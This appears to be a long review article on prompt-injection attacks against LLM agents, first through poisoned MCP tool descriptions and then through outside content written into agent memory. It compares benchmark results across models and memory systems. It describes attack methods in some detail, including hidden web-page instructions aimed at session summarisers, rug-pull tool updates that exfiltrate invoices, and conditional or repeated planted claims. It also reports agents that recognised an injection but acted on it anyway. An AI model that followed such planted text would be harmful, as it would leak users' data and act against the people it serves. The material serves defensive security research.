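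Across the 13 models, those that completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks, with a correlation of −0.572. That accounts for about a third of the variation between models, and the sample is small. There were also clear exceptions, such as GPT-5, which completed more tasks than GPT-4o (15.9% against 9.0%) but was somewhat less susceptible (37.6% against 42.0%). Zong and colleagues found no significant difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models, so it is doubtful that the large effect of reasoning in Qwen3-8B holds generally.

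The type of attack mattered more than the choice of model. Among poisoned descriptions, those that redirected the agent to a different tool succeeded 70.6% of the time, while the other kinds averaged 19.1%. Attacks that tampered with the host application's own messages averaged 81.9%, but they require far more access than writing a tool description does. Attacks succeeded most often on financial tasks (46.6%) and least often on web searches (30.3%). Zong and colleagues suggest that financial tasks involve longer series of tool calls, which give attackers more opportunities to interfere.

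Warnings and filters did little in either study. In MCP-SafetyBench, adding a safety instruction to the user's request lowered the average attack success rate from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. In MCP-TDP, a filter lowered the rate for GPT-4o from 99.7% to 84.4%, but the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose slightly.

The same model can look safe in one test and defenceless in another:

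| Model | Liu and colleagues | Zong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.7% | 31.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% | 33.1% |

Zong and colleagues included attacks other than poisoned descriptions, which explains part of the difference. But in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a test for developers of MCP servers, tool poisoning alone succeeded against GPT-4o in only 25.1% of runs. Success rates therefore depend on the particular set of attacks as well as the model, so comparisons between models are informative only within one benchmark.

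### Results for models from 2026

The largest comparison to include recent models is *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), by Shaikh and Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace. From 22 to 24 July 2026, they tested each of 18 models in 12 set-ups and 45 attack scenarios, a total of 9,720 combinations. Eleven of the set-ups used frameworks, which are ready-made code for building agents, and one used OpenAI's programming interface directly.

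Each agent was connected to an honest server with tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious server. The researchers planted a secret in a file and ran a server of their own to play the attacker's, so that they could see whether the secret arrived. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs overall. The models differed enormously:

| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
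| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models were far harder to deceive than its older ones, so more capable models are not always easier to deceive. Mistral's newer Large 3, however, was about twice as susceptible as Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli infer that a company's effort to train its models against such attacks matters more than the models' size or age, though they have no direct measure of that effort.

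Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs, citing the poisoned description, whereas every model in MCPTox had refused less than 3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in ten runs. In four of them, it identified the text as a prompt injection but made the harmful call anyway.

DeepSeek-R1 scored only 3.6% here, although it had exceeded 60% in MCPTox and reached 90% in MCP-TDP. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure whether the models could complete ordinary tasks without an attack, so a model with a low rate may have seldom used its tools properly rather than resisting the attacks. This is less likely for Claude Opus 4.8, which gave many explicit refusals. All the attacks also derived from published techniques, which a model may have learned to recognise in training without being equally resistant to new ones.

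This test counts several degrees of harm as success. The researchers' server received the planted secret in 255 runs, or 2.8% of the valid ones. In another 487, the agent contacted that server without delivering the secret. Most of the remaining successes were calls to the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the calls but were not built to send anything over the network. The 2.8% figure therefore probably understates what a real attacker would have obtained.

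Almost all the resistance to the attacks came from the models rather than the frameworks. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found that none inspected a tool's description before passing it to the model. Attacks succeeded at nearly identical rates in nine of the 12 set-ups, between 23.4% and 26.1%. Two set-ups resisted attacks better, but not by design. Pydantic AI, for example, rejects a tool whose name duplicates an existing one, which blocked some attacks before they reached the model.

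A smaller comparison also found improvement in newer models, but only against attacks that relied on how a tool was described. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) examined tools that web pages offer to an agent, and compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of the five description attacks became less successful with the newer models, by 13 to 18 percentage points. The other two did not change, and one of those had never worked. Attacks that exploited the protocol still succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts. Training a model to resist suspicious text evidently does little against attacks that don't depend on wording.

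### Microsoft's warning

On 30 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) warned companies about poisoned tool descriptions in a post on its security blog. The post describes a finance department whose agent helps analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent can reach a list of approved suppliers, a mailbox and an outside MCP server that checks bank details. The employee responsible for the service has approved the server, but nobody has separately reviewed its security.

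A developer then updates the outside server. The tool's name and the summary shown to users stay the same, but the description now contains an instruction to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the next check. The new description takes effect at once in configurations that don't require fresh approval for changes. When an analyst asks a routine question about one supplier, the agent gathers the invoices, sends the summary along with the bank details and receives a plausible confirmation. This gives the attacker the invoice data, while the analyst sees a normal answer.

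This is a rug pull, and Microsoft credits Invariant Labs with first disclosing the techniques. Microsoft stresses that each action looks legitimate on its own, because the company approved the tool, the analyst had permission to view the invoices and the server was on the list of permitted destinations. It advises companies to review a change to a tool's description as strictly as a change to the agent's system prompt, because the model may act on either.

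The finance department is an illustration, but Microsoft states that such techniques were "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents". It gives no number of attacks, names no affected organisation and doesn't explain whether it means criminal attacks or tests by researchers. The post is good evidence that Microsoft considers the threat serious enough to warn its customers, but weak evidence of how often criminals use poisoned descriptions.

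## How outside content gets written into memory

Text that an agent has saved to memory can keep affecting it long after the source is gone, whereas a poisoned tool description stops affecting it once the user disconnects the server that provides it. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how one web page could plant instructions in the memory of an agent built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service that companies use to create their own agents.

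### A web page in the session summary

In Bedrock Agents, memory consists mainly of session summaries. When a session ends or times out, a language model summarises the conversation, and the service adds the summary to the system prompt of the same user's later sessions. According to the Amazon Web Services documentation page *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory*, developers have to turn memory on and can keep the summaries for up to 365 days.

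The researchers built a travel assistant that could read web pages and book, look up and cancel trips. It ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model and used Amazon's default prompt templates. They turned on memory, gave each user a separate store and turned off Bedrock Guardrails, an optional filter. The attacker had no access to the system and could only persuade a user to give the assistant a link.

The link led to a guide to American national parks, with instructions hidden in the page's code. The assistant answered the user's question about the parks and showed no sign of an attack, because the attacker had written the instructions for the model that would later summarise the session. The summary correctly recorded the user's request and the assistant's actions, but it also included the attacker's instructions under an invented heading. When the user came back days later to book a flight, the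 assistant made the booking and confirmed it as usual, but it also sent the booking details to the attacker's server through the tool it used to read web pages.

The attack depended on two design choices. First, the summarising model received the whole conversation, including the text of any page the assistant had fetched, and the default template included an instruction not to forget any detail. Second, the service put the summary in the next session's system prompt, so text from a web page appeared alongside the developer's own instructions.

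A user who watched the conversation closely would not have noticed, because the service writes the summary after the session ends. Users can view and delete the stored summaries at any time, but the assistant behaved normally, so they had no reason to look.

Unit 42 reported a single demonstration on an agent with few protections and gave no success rate. Amazon replied that turning on Guardrails would be effective against the attack. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, Amazon closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can still use it.

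### The four write channels

In a June 2026 paper, Dash and colleagues classify such summaries as one of four "write channels", the routes by which agents save long-term memories. The channels differ in what starts a write and in who or what determines the content.

An explicit instruction to remember something makes the agent immediately write the specified content to memory. The feature is meant to help users, such as the owner of a small firm who wants the agent to remember that a client pays in euros. But if a stranger's email contains a similar request and the model treats it as the owner's, the agent stores what the stranger specified.

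A retention policy is a standing rule in the system prompt, such as an instruction to save relevant information. The model applies this rule to whatever it reads during a task and selects what to save without a separate request. An outsider can influence that selection by writing something that seems useful. For example, the agent may save a false payment procedure from an email even if the email contains no command.

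Compaction condenses a long history into a summary when the context window fills up or the session ends. The summarising prompt and the model determine what the summary keeps. Bedrock's session summaries are produced this way. Some agents also save notes just before compaction. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a silent step, on by default, that reminds the agent to save important context before the summary replaces the conversation.

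In the last channel, the agent turns its own experience into a reusable procedure, which HERMES calls a skill. It may write one after completing a new kind of task, recovering from an error or being corrected by the user. In this channel the model judges the record of its own actions, whereas under a retention policy it judges the content it has read. If a hostile file led the agent to take an extra step, that step can become part of the procedure.

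Dash and colleagues call the explicit instruction a direct write, because the agent needs no judgement to carry it out, and call the other three inferred writes. In practice, several parties can share the decision. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a feature of OpenClaw that wakes the agent at intervals to check sources such as email. These checks run in the same session as the user's conversation, but the chat window normally doesn't show what the agent has read.

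Researchers ran five OpenClaw agents with different personalities, all using Claude Haiku 4.5, on a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents. During their background checks, the agents read posts containing false claims, such as a recommendation for a software version with a known security flaw, and comments agreeing with them. The posts contained no instructions to the agents. After some unrelated tasks, the user ended the session, in some cases after asking the agent to save notes. The researchers then tested in a new session whether the false claim affected the agent's advice.

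| What the user asked for | False claim saved | Agent misled in the new session |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint to note anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| Polite request to save what it had learned | 40.0% | 24.4% |
| Instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% |
| Request to review the session and save useful findings to its memory file | 91.1% | 75.6% |

Both columns give shares of all runs. The last column is for agents without web search in the new session. With search available, the highest figure fell from 75.6% to 42.2%.

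The user requested these writes, a stranger supplied the false claim, and the model chose to include it. This doesn't fit neatly into the four channels, because an explicit instruction is supposed to specify what the agent should store, while a request to save everything important leaves that choice to the model. The user had never seen the posts, so they could hardly have meant to include them. Users who ask for thorough notes may be at greater risk, since the most thorough request produced the most false memories.

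### Nine weaknesses in models, prompts and systems

Dash and colleagues attribute the channels' vulnerability to nine weaknesses, two of which are in the model. The model doesn't reliably separate instructions from data, so outside text can pass for a request to save something. It also has trouble telling which source a statement came from when several sources share a context window.

Developers' prompts can also let outside content into memory. Their retention policies are often vague, which leaves the model to decide what counts as important. Summarising prompts usually lack an instruction to treat text from untrusted sources differently, so a claim from a web page can end up in the summary beside something the user said.

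The other five are in the system around the model:

- Nothing checks an entry between the model's decision to save it and the moment it is in the store.
- All sources share one context window, where hostile text can influence decisions about what to save.
- Compaction starts when the text reaches a certain length, and outsiders can affect that length through the content they supply.
- HERMES saves new skills without inspecting them.
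- HERMES also revises its skills after using them and treats steps that ran without an error as confirmed. Later steps may come to depend on a harmful one, which makes it harder to remove.

The list comes from an analysis of how the agents work. The paper's experiments link each type of attack to several weaknesses, but they don't remove the weaknesses one at a time, so they can't show how much each one contributes. They also test each planted memory in only one later session, which isn't enough to show whether a poisoned skill gets worse as HERMES revises it.

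HERMES may now have more protection than the list suggests. According to *Persistent Memory*, documentation from its developer, Nous Research, the agent scans new memory entries for signs of prompt injection or data theft and blocks those that match. The scan might stop an obvious command, but it could miss a false payment procedure, which need not contain anything suspicious. It also does not establish where an entry came from.

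The division between model and system weaknesses is also not clear-cut. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested how nine coding agents compact, or summarise, their conversations. Five of them convert the conversation to plain text first. The other four keep a separate record of whether each message came from the user or a tool. Dabirsiaghi planted a false approval in content that the agents read, and ran each agent's real summarising prompt 15 times across three models. The five plain-text agents recorded the approval as the user's own instruction in 87% to 100% of runs, while the other four never did.

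A model can't be expected to identify the source of a statement if the host application has already discarded that information. Some failures that look like the model's inability to track sources may therefore be faults in the application's code, which developers can fix without waiting for better models. A separate test supports this: one of the five agents gave similar results, between 67% and 69%, with models from three different companies.

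When a summary wrongly attributes planted text to the user, it can influence an agent almost as much as a real instruction. In another of Dabirsiaghi's experiments, agents received summaries saying that the user had put one of a program's files off limits. They avoided the file in 92% of their plans when the restriction came from planted text, 98% when the user had really imposed it, and 6% when nobody had. Planted claims in the first summary stayed in every later one over five rounds of compaction.

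These summaries let a long session continue and aren't necessarily saved to persistent memory. But agents that save their summaries, as Bedrock Agents does, could keep the same mistake for months.

### How MPBench measures an attack

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, to measure how often attacks through the four channels succeed. In each case, the agent performs an ordinary task, such as reading a document or managing a calendar, using material that contains hostile text. After the session, a language-model judge checks the agent's memory for the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. In a second session, the agent is asked about a related subject, and the judge checks whether its answer or actions reflect the instruction.

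The cases cover six classes of attack:

- **Explicit commands** tell the agent to remember something or present a false statement as the user's preference.
- **Conditional commands** take effect only after the user gives an ordinary reply, such as agreeing to something.
- **Repeated claims** appear several times, so that compaction treats them as important.
- **False facts** contain no command but look like information worth saving.
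- **False precedents** are invented records of tasks that supposedly went well.
- **Poisoned procedures** add a harmful step to a task that the agent may turn into a skill.

Each class has 600 cases except poisoned procedures, which has 240. The poisoned-procedure cases ran only on HERMES because OpenClaw did not create skills in this way, so OpenClaw ran 3,000 cases. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B with their default prompts and memory settings.

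### Results for OpenClaw and HERMES

The write rate, or the share of attempts that left the planted content in memory, averaged 34.25% on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES. The later-action rate averaged 17.40% on OpenClaw and 64.70% on HERMES, but it counts only cases in which the write had succeeded. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that passed both stages:

*P*(saved and acted on) = *P*(saved) × *P*(acted on, given saved)

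For conditional commands, the product is 0.679 × 0.138, or about 9%, on OpenClaw and 0.760 × 0.928, or about 70%, on HERMES. Judged by write rates alone (68% and 76%), the two agents would look almost equally vulnerable to this attack.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: acted on, if saved | OpenClaw: both | HERMES: saved | HERMES: acted on, if saved | HERMES: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
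| Explicit commands | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional commands | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repeated claims | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| False facts | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False precedents | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Poisoned procedures | not tested | not tested | not tested | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |
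| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

On average, an attack was about eight times as likely to pass both stages on HERMES as on OpenClaw. The paper's introduction averages the two agents' results, giving a write rate of 50.46% and a later-action rate of 41.05%, but these figures don't represent either agent well.

The joint rates also change the ranking of the attacks. OpenClaw saved conditional commands nearly four times as often as explicit ones, but it acted on explicit ones more often once they were saved. The two attacks therefore had similar overall success rates, at 9.4% and 8.1%.

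Conditional commands resemble Rehberger's 2025 attack on Gemini, which also waited for the user's next reply. Their high write rate on both agents may have the same cause as that attack's success. The user has just agreed to something when the agent saves the content, so the write can look like something the user wanted.

On HERMES, explicit commands to save something had the lowest write rate of any attack class, lower even than false facts with no command in them. Dash and colleagues classify the first three attacks in the table as strong-signal, because their text contains a recognisable pattern, and the rest as weak-signal. HERMES saved strong-signal and weak-signal attacks at nearly the same average rate, 68% and 65%, compared with 44% and 20% on OpenClaw. The existing prompt-injection filters that the researchers tried detected fewer of the weak-signal attacks.

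### Why HERMES was easier to poison

Because both agents ran on the same model, the difference must come largely from the programs around it. One of the two main reasons Dash and colleagues give is that HERMES has a more permissive retention policy, so it saves more of what it reads. The difference is clearest for false facts, which are saved only if the model classifies them as worth keeping. HERMES saved 64.50% of them, while OpenClaw saved 8.33%.

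The other reason is that HERMES loads its whole memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw has to search for an entry. Nous Research describes this memory as two files, one for the agent's notes and one for the user's profile. The notes file is limited to 2,200 characters and typically holds 8 to 15 entries, and the profile typically holds 5 to 10. A planted note is therefore one of perhaps two dozen entries loaded in every session, whatever the user asks about.

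HERMES's small memory may also have contributed to the high write rate. The researchers treat 2,200 characters as a compaction threshold that hostile content can easily reach, but the current documentation describes it as a hard limit. If a new entry would exceed the limit, the write fails, and the agent has to shorten or delete older entries before trying again.

These explanations are plausible, but comparing two complete agents can't distinguish between them. A better test would change only the retention policy or only the loading method within one agent. The paper concludes that agents which write and retrieve more freely are "proportionally easier to poison", but two agents are too few to establish any proportion.

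The paper's account of how OpenClaw retrieves memory is also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues report that the version they used, from January 2026, loaded MEMORY.md into the system prompt when a session started. The agent kept its daily notes in other files. A planted note's effect could therefore depend on which file the agent put it in, but MPBench's results are not broken down by file.

This might explain why the two studies of OpenClaw got such different results. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, no agent was misled when the user hadn't asked it to save anything, so the misleading advice probably came from the saved notes. If so, 61% to 67% of the saved claims misled the agent after the three milder requests, and 83% did after the strongest request, which named MEMORY.md. In MPBench, OpenClaw acted on only 5.93% of the false facts it had saved, or about three cases out of 50. The studies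 used different models and questions, and one gave its agents persuasive comments as well as false posts. Even so, OpenClaw does not always act on saved false facts as rarely as it did in MPBench.

### How far the MPBench rates apply

MPBench's main limitation is that it tests only one model, GPT-OSS-120B, which may be more or less likely than others to save outside content or act on it later. *MemPoison* (2026) suggests that the problem is not confined to one model. Across ten agents without defences, poisoned memory moved answers towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Content that arrived through tools or other agents had more effect than content from users. These figures measure influence on answers, so they can't replace MPBench's separate rates for saving content and acting on it.

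MPBench also simplifies how hostile text reaches the agent. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers put the text in a labelled block beside the user's request, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool, and told the agent to treat the block as untrusted. This could skew the results either way. The warning may have made the agent more careful than usual, but the agent was also certain to receive the text, whereas it might never open the email in a real mailbox.

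The second session has a similar problem because its question always concerns a subject related to the planted memory. The later-action rate therefore applies only to sessions in which the memory is relevant. If the firm's owner asks about invoices once a month, a false note about invoices will have far fewer opportunities to affect the model's actions. Automatic loading then matters less, because the model may have no reason to use the note even when it is in the context window.

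OpenClaw's design has since changed, so MPBench's figures for it describe an earlier version. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes a system that labels outside content as untrusted and keeps it out of the files that load automatically, although the agent can still find it by searching. OpenClaw acknowledges that a tool with file access can still write to memory directly, and that the restrictions don't prevent every poisoning attack. As of November 2026, HERMES still saved memories without asking for approval by default.

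## What a poisoned memory does over many sessions

Dash and colleagues followed each planted memory into only one later session. Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo, published in November 2026, to follow planted content over many sessions. It separately measures whether the memory system saves the content, whether a later search retrieves it, and whether the model acts on it.

MemoryDojo has 155 trajectories, each a series of 3 to 60 tasks. The agent does one task per session and keeps the same memory throughout. The tasks come from AgentDojo's four domains: office work, travel, banking and Slack. In the usual set-up, the attacker acts only once, by adding text to one tool result in the first session. The attacker's goal might be to get the agent to send $10 to an outside account or recommend a particular hotel.

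### From storage to action

The researchers compared five memory systems that developers can add to an agent: A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora. With Graphiti as the memory and GPT-5.6-Luna as the model, the planted content was in memory after the first session in 98% of runs. It came back in 33% of later sessions, and the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8% of later tasks.

These percentages have different denominators. The write rate (98%) is a share of runs. The retrieval rate (33%) and the later-action rate (8%) are shares of all later sessions, including those in runs where the memory system had saved nothing. The write rate also counts fragments of the planted text, which may be too incomplete to do harm.

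The retrieval and later-action rates are connected:

*P*(acted on) = *P*(retrieved) × *P*(acted on, given retrieved)

Graphiti returned the planted content 33.4% of the time, and the model acted on it 23.2% of the time when it was in the context window, giving a later-action rate of 0.334 × 0.232 = 0.078. With A-MEM, Letta and Memora, the model acted on planted content in its context window at almost the same rate. Graphiti's later-action rate was lower because it returned the content less often.

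| Memory system | Runs with content saved | Later sessions with content retrieved | Later tasks with attacker's action | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

The table covers the 93 trajectories that stay within one domain. Much of the difference between systems comes from how they store and search memories. Graphiti saves the text of each session and extracts facts about people, things and the relations between them. Its search returns up to ten of these facts, without the session text. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word, but the facts its search returned did not include it.

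A-MEM saves each session as a note that can keep much of the original wording, and links it to related notes. A search returns up to five notes, including linked ones, so the planted text can come back along with the rest of its session. Memora links each fact to the session it came from, and a search may follow those links, so it can return hostile text through a harmless fact.

Mem0's later-action rate was almost the same as Graphiti's, but for a different reason. Mem0 uses a language model to extract separate facts from a session, and the planted content survived extraction in only 61% of runs. Once the content was saved, Mem0 retrieved it often, but the model acted on it in 14% of those sessions, compared with about 23% for the other systems. Extraction may have removed part of the instruction, though the paper includes no test of this.

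Extraction can also make a false statement more convincing. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave Mem0 a casual remark that someone had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. In all ten tests, Mem0 turned such remarks into definite statements that Alice was an administrator, while a store that kept the original wording never did. In another test, five models decided whether to grant Alice's requests for access. All five granted unauthorised access in 81% of cases when the false claim was a flat statement, but in 0% to 40% when it included the word "probably".

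Kwon's scenarios were few and artificial, and they concerned a false fact, whereas MemoryDojo mostly plants instructions. Extraction might therefore weaken a planted instruction but strengthen a false fact. *MemPoison* suggests that extraction reduces poisoning on balance. Across ten models, memories of raw text usually produced the most poisoned answers, and memories of extracted facts produced fewer, though still a substantial number.

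Agents can also fail to retrieve ordinary memories they have stored. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tested whether agents could use a fact after 38 unrelated sessions. Most memory systems answered a direct question about the fact almost perfectly. When a request depended on the fact without mentioning it, the fact reached the model in only 0.8% to 12% of runs. One system could recall a user's nut allergy when asked, but still recommended macarons, which contain almonds. A low retrieval rate for planted content may therefore reflect a search that also misses useful memories. Improving that search could make poisoning more effective.

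In 21% to 25% of runs, depending on the memory system, the agent acted on the hostile text in the same session it arrived. With A-MEM, however, the text affected at least one later task in 46% of runs.

### Persistence and propagation

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which planted content can return in a later session. In persistence, the agent retrieves an entry that the memory system wrote when the hostile text first arrived. In propagation, the agent retrieves an entry that the system created or rewrote afterwards and that also contains the planted content.

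Suppose a planted note causes the small firm's agent to forward an invoice to a stranger. At the end of the session, the agent saves a record of what it did. The record is accurate, but it looks like a precedent for forwarding the next invoice. If the owner later finds and deletes the note, the record remains.

Persistence of the original entries was more common than spread to later ones. Among the sessions in which Graphiti returned planted content, 82% involved only original entries, 5% only later ones, and 13% both. For A-MEM, the shares were 60%, 8% and 32%, so removing just the original entry would have left planted content in the context window in about 40% of these sessions. The researchers suggest that several matching entries can also make an instruction look like an established rule.

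MemoryDojo may understate propagation in some products. It leaves retrieved memories out of the record it gives the memory system after each session, so that old entries aren't copied back in each time. Planted content can therefore spread only if the agent repeats or acts on it, or if the memory system rewrites other entries to include it. An agent that summarises everything in its context window, including retrieved memories, could spread the content without acting on it.

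Persistence can also concentrate the harm in a few runs. With Letta, 17% of runs had an affected later task, and 15% of all later tasks were affected. Longer runs contribute more tasks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the attack affected most later tasks in those runs. Graphiti had more affected runs (25%) but about half as many affected tasks.

Letta keeps a block of "core memory" that it supplies in every session, whatever the user asks for. In longer trajectories that mixed all four domains, the later-action rate of the other four systems fell as sessions passed, but Letta's stayed at around 15%, even more than 30 sessions after the hostile text arrived.

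### Unrelated tasks and fifty earlier sessions

In the mixed trajectories, the agent with A-MEM carried out the attacker's goal in 22% of later tasks in the domain the attack targeted, but in only 3.5% of tasks in other domains. Retrieval of the poisoned memory fell much less, from 82% to 66%. Most of the protection therefore came from the model usually ignoring instructions unrelated to its task, such as an instruction about payments while it was planning a trip.

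The agents in these tests began with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the 31 mixed trajectories with a memory that already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. They tested four attack goals on each trajectory, for 124 runs per memory system.

They had also found that planted texts adapted to each memory system raised the later-action rate for all five. The paper doesn't specify which texts the mixed runs used, so the following figures are best compared with one another, not with the earlier table.

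| Memory system | Content retrieved: empty start | Content retrieved: with history | Tasks affected: empty start | Tasks affected: with history | Runs affected: empty start | Runs affected: with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0% | 37.9% | 0% |
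| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The history of earlier conversations hardly changed how often the planted content was written to memory. It mainly made the content less likely to be retrieved, because memory now held many other entries. Similarly, in the hospital experiment, a few legitimate records defeated most MINJA attacks, although here the earlier conversations were unrelated to the attack.

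Letta's results changed the most when its memory already held other content. It still saved some of the planted content in 96% of runs, but this didn't affect later tasks in any of the 124 runs. Yang and colleagues think the existing memories may have influenced what Letta moved into its core memory. If so, harmless content could easily fill core memory first, even though core memory was the feature that made the attack so persistent when Letta started with an empty memory. The result applies to one version of Letta and one model, so it doesn't show that Letta is safe in ordinary use.

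Memora had at least one affected task in 45% of runs, although only 5% of later tasks were affected. The share of tasks is the better measure for an attack that biases hotel recommendations, because it indicates how often users would receive a biased one. If the attacker wants a bank transfer, a single affected task may be enough, so the share of runs is more relevant.

Poisoning also affected memories unrelated to the attack. At the end of each trajectory, the researchers asked a question about the earlier conversations. Agents using A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 answered less accurately when their memory had been poisoned.

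### Tests with one matching request

Two other studies from 2026 report much higher rates, largely because they measure something narrower. *Hidden in Memory*, from May, introduced the term "sleeper memory poisoning" for an attack in which a document makes an assistant save a false memory about its user. The memory has no visible effect until a later conversation makes it relevant.

The researchers first tested six models on 700 pairs, each matching a document with an attacker's goal. In 500 pairs, the goal was to change what the assistant told the user, for example by inventing a preference for some brand. In the other 200, it was to make an agent take a harmful action. When the model controlled its own memory, it saved the false preferences and beliefs in 64% to nearly 100% of attempts. For harmful actions, the rate ranged from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97% for GPT-5.4.

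The researchers then mixed planted memories with harmless ones and opened new sessions, half with a related request and half with an unrelated one. Planted memories caused the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations, which is the paper's best-known result. That range covers only agent tasks with a related request where the planted memory was already in the context window. The ICML conference abstract, *Hidden in Memory*, instead describes the range as a share of successful injections, which would include memories that the agent never retrieved. The definitions in the full paper support the narrower reading.

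An appendix combines all three stages for five of the models. These are its results for harmful actions when the later request was related:

| Model | Saved | Retrieved, if saved | Acted on, if retrieved | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60% |
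| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 100% | 100% | 3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a low overall rate because it saved almost none of the planted instructions. It acted on all three that it saved, and on 60% in the separate test where the researchers supplied the memories. Its saving rate for harmful actions was also low, at 5.5% of attempts, in the tests where a separate memory manager decided what to save.

For unrelated later requests, no model's overall rate exceeded 5% when a separate model picked out the relevant memories. When the host application instead loaded every memory in every session, the rate was 7% to 11% for the four models other than Claude.

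When models didn't act on a planted memory, they usually didn't refuse openly. GPT-5.4 refused openly in 6 of 103 such cases and Claude in 49 of 134. In most of the others, the agent carried on with the user's task. This avoids harm in that session, but the user gets no warning and the memory stays in the store, where a more closely related request may retrieve it later.

The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each site saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This confirms that the problem exists in real products, but it doesn't give a success rate for new attempts, because these attacks had already worked.

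In July 2026, Torres and colleagues studied an office assistant that reads email and calendar invitations. Before each attack, the assistant's memory held the events of a simulated working week. The researchers wrote 16 attack scenarios, such as a message falsely claiming that a colleague's address had changed, and ran each one five times with five memory designs and four models.

In these tests, agents saved planted content about 98% of the time on average, and it influenced their later behaviour about 60% of the time. The paper calls the second figure an "activation rate after retrieval", so it may exclude cases in which the search missed the entry. Excluding them would make little difference for GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because retrieval averaged around 94% with those models.

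The 60% and the 8% to 21% of later tasks in MemoryDojo's single-domain runs measure different things. The assistant received one request per scenario, written to match the planted memory, while MemoryDojo counts every later task, including those that give the agent no opportunity to do what the attacker wants. The 60% is therefore a better guide to what happens when a user makes a request that matches the planted memory, while MemoryDojo's range better indicates how often harm occurs over a series of varied tasks.

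The form of the memory mattered here too. ExpeL, which stores records of past work as examples to learn from, had the lowest rates, between 28% and 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think models treat an example as less authoritative than a fact. But ExpeL was the most vulnerable to an ordinary prompt injection from AgentDojo, which took effect immediately in 92% of attempts. The other designs mostly resisted it. They saved its text about as often as they saved the researchers' own messages, but it rarely affected later sessions, partly because searches seldom returned it.

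### Do stronger models resist better?

The weakest model in the office study, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least affected. With one memory design, it often asked for more information or called the wrong tool, so it failed at both the attacker's task and the user's. The same pattern appeared in AgentDojo, and it is weak evidence about whether a model can recognise a false memory.

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested models' judgement more directly, using outdated notes instead of planted ones. They gave four sizes of the Qwen3 model a current, authoritative source, such as a calendar showing a meeting in Room B, and an old note placing it in Room A. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the old note 19% of the time. The three larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, almost never did.

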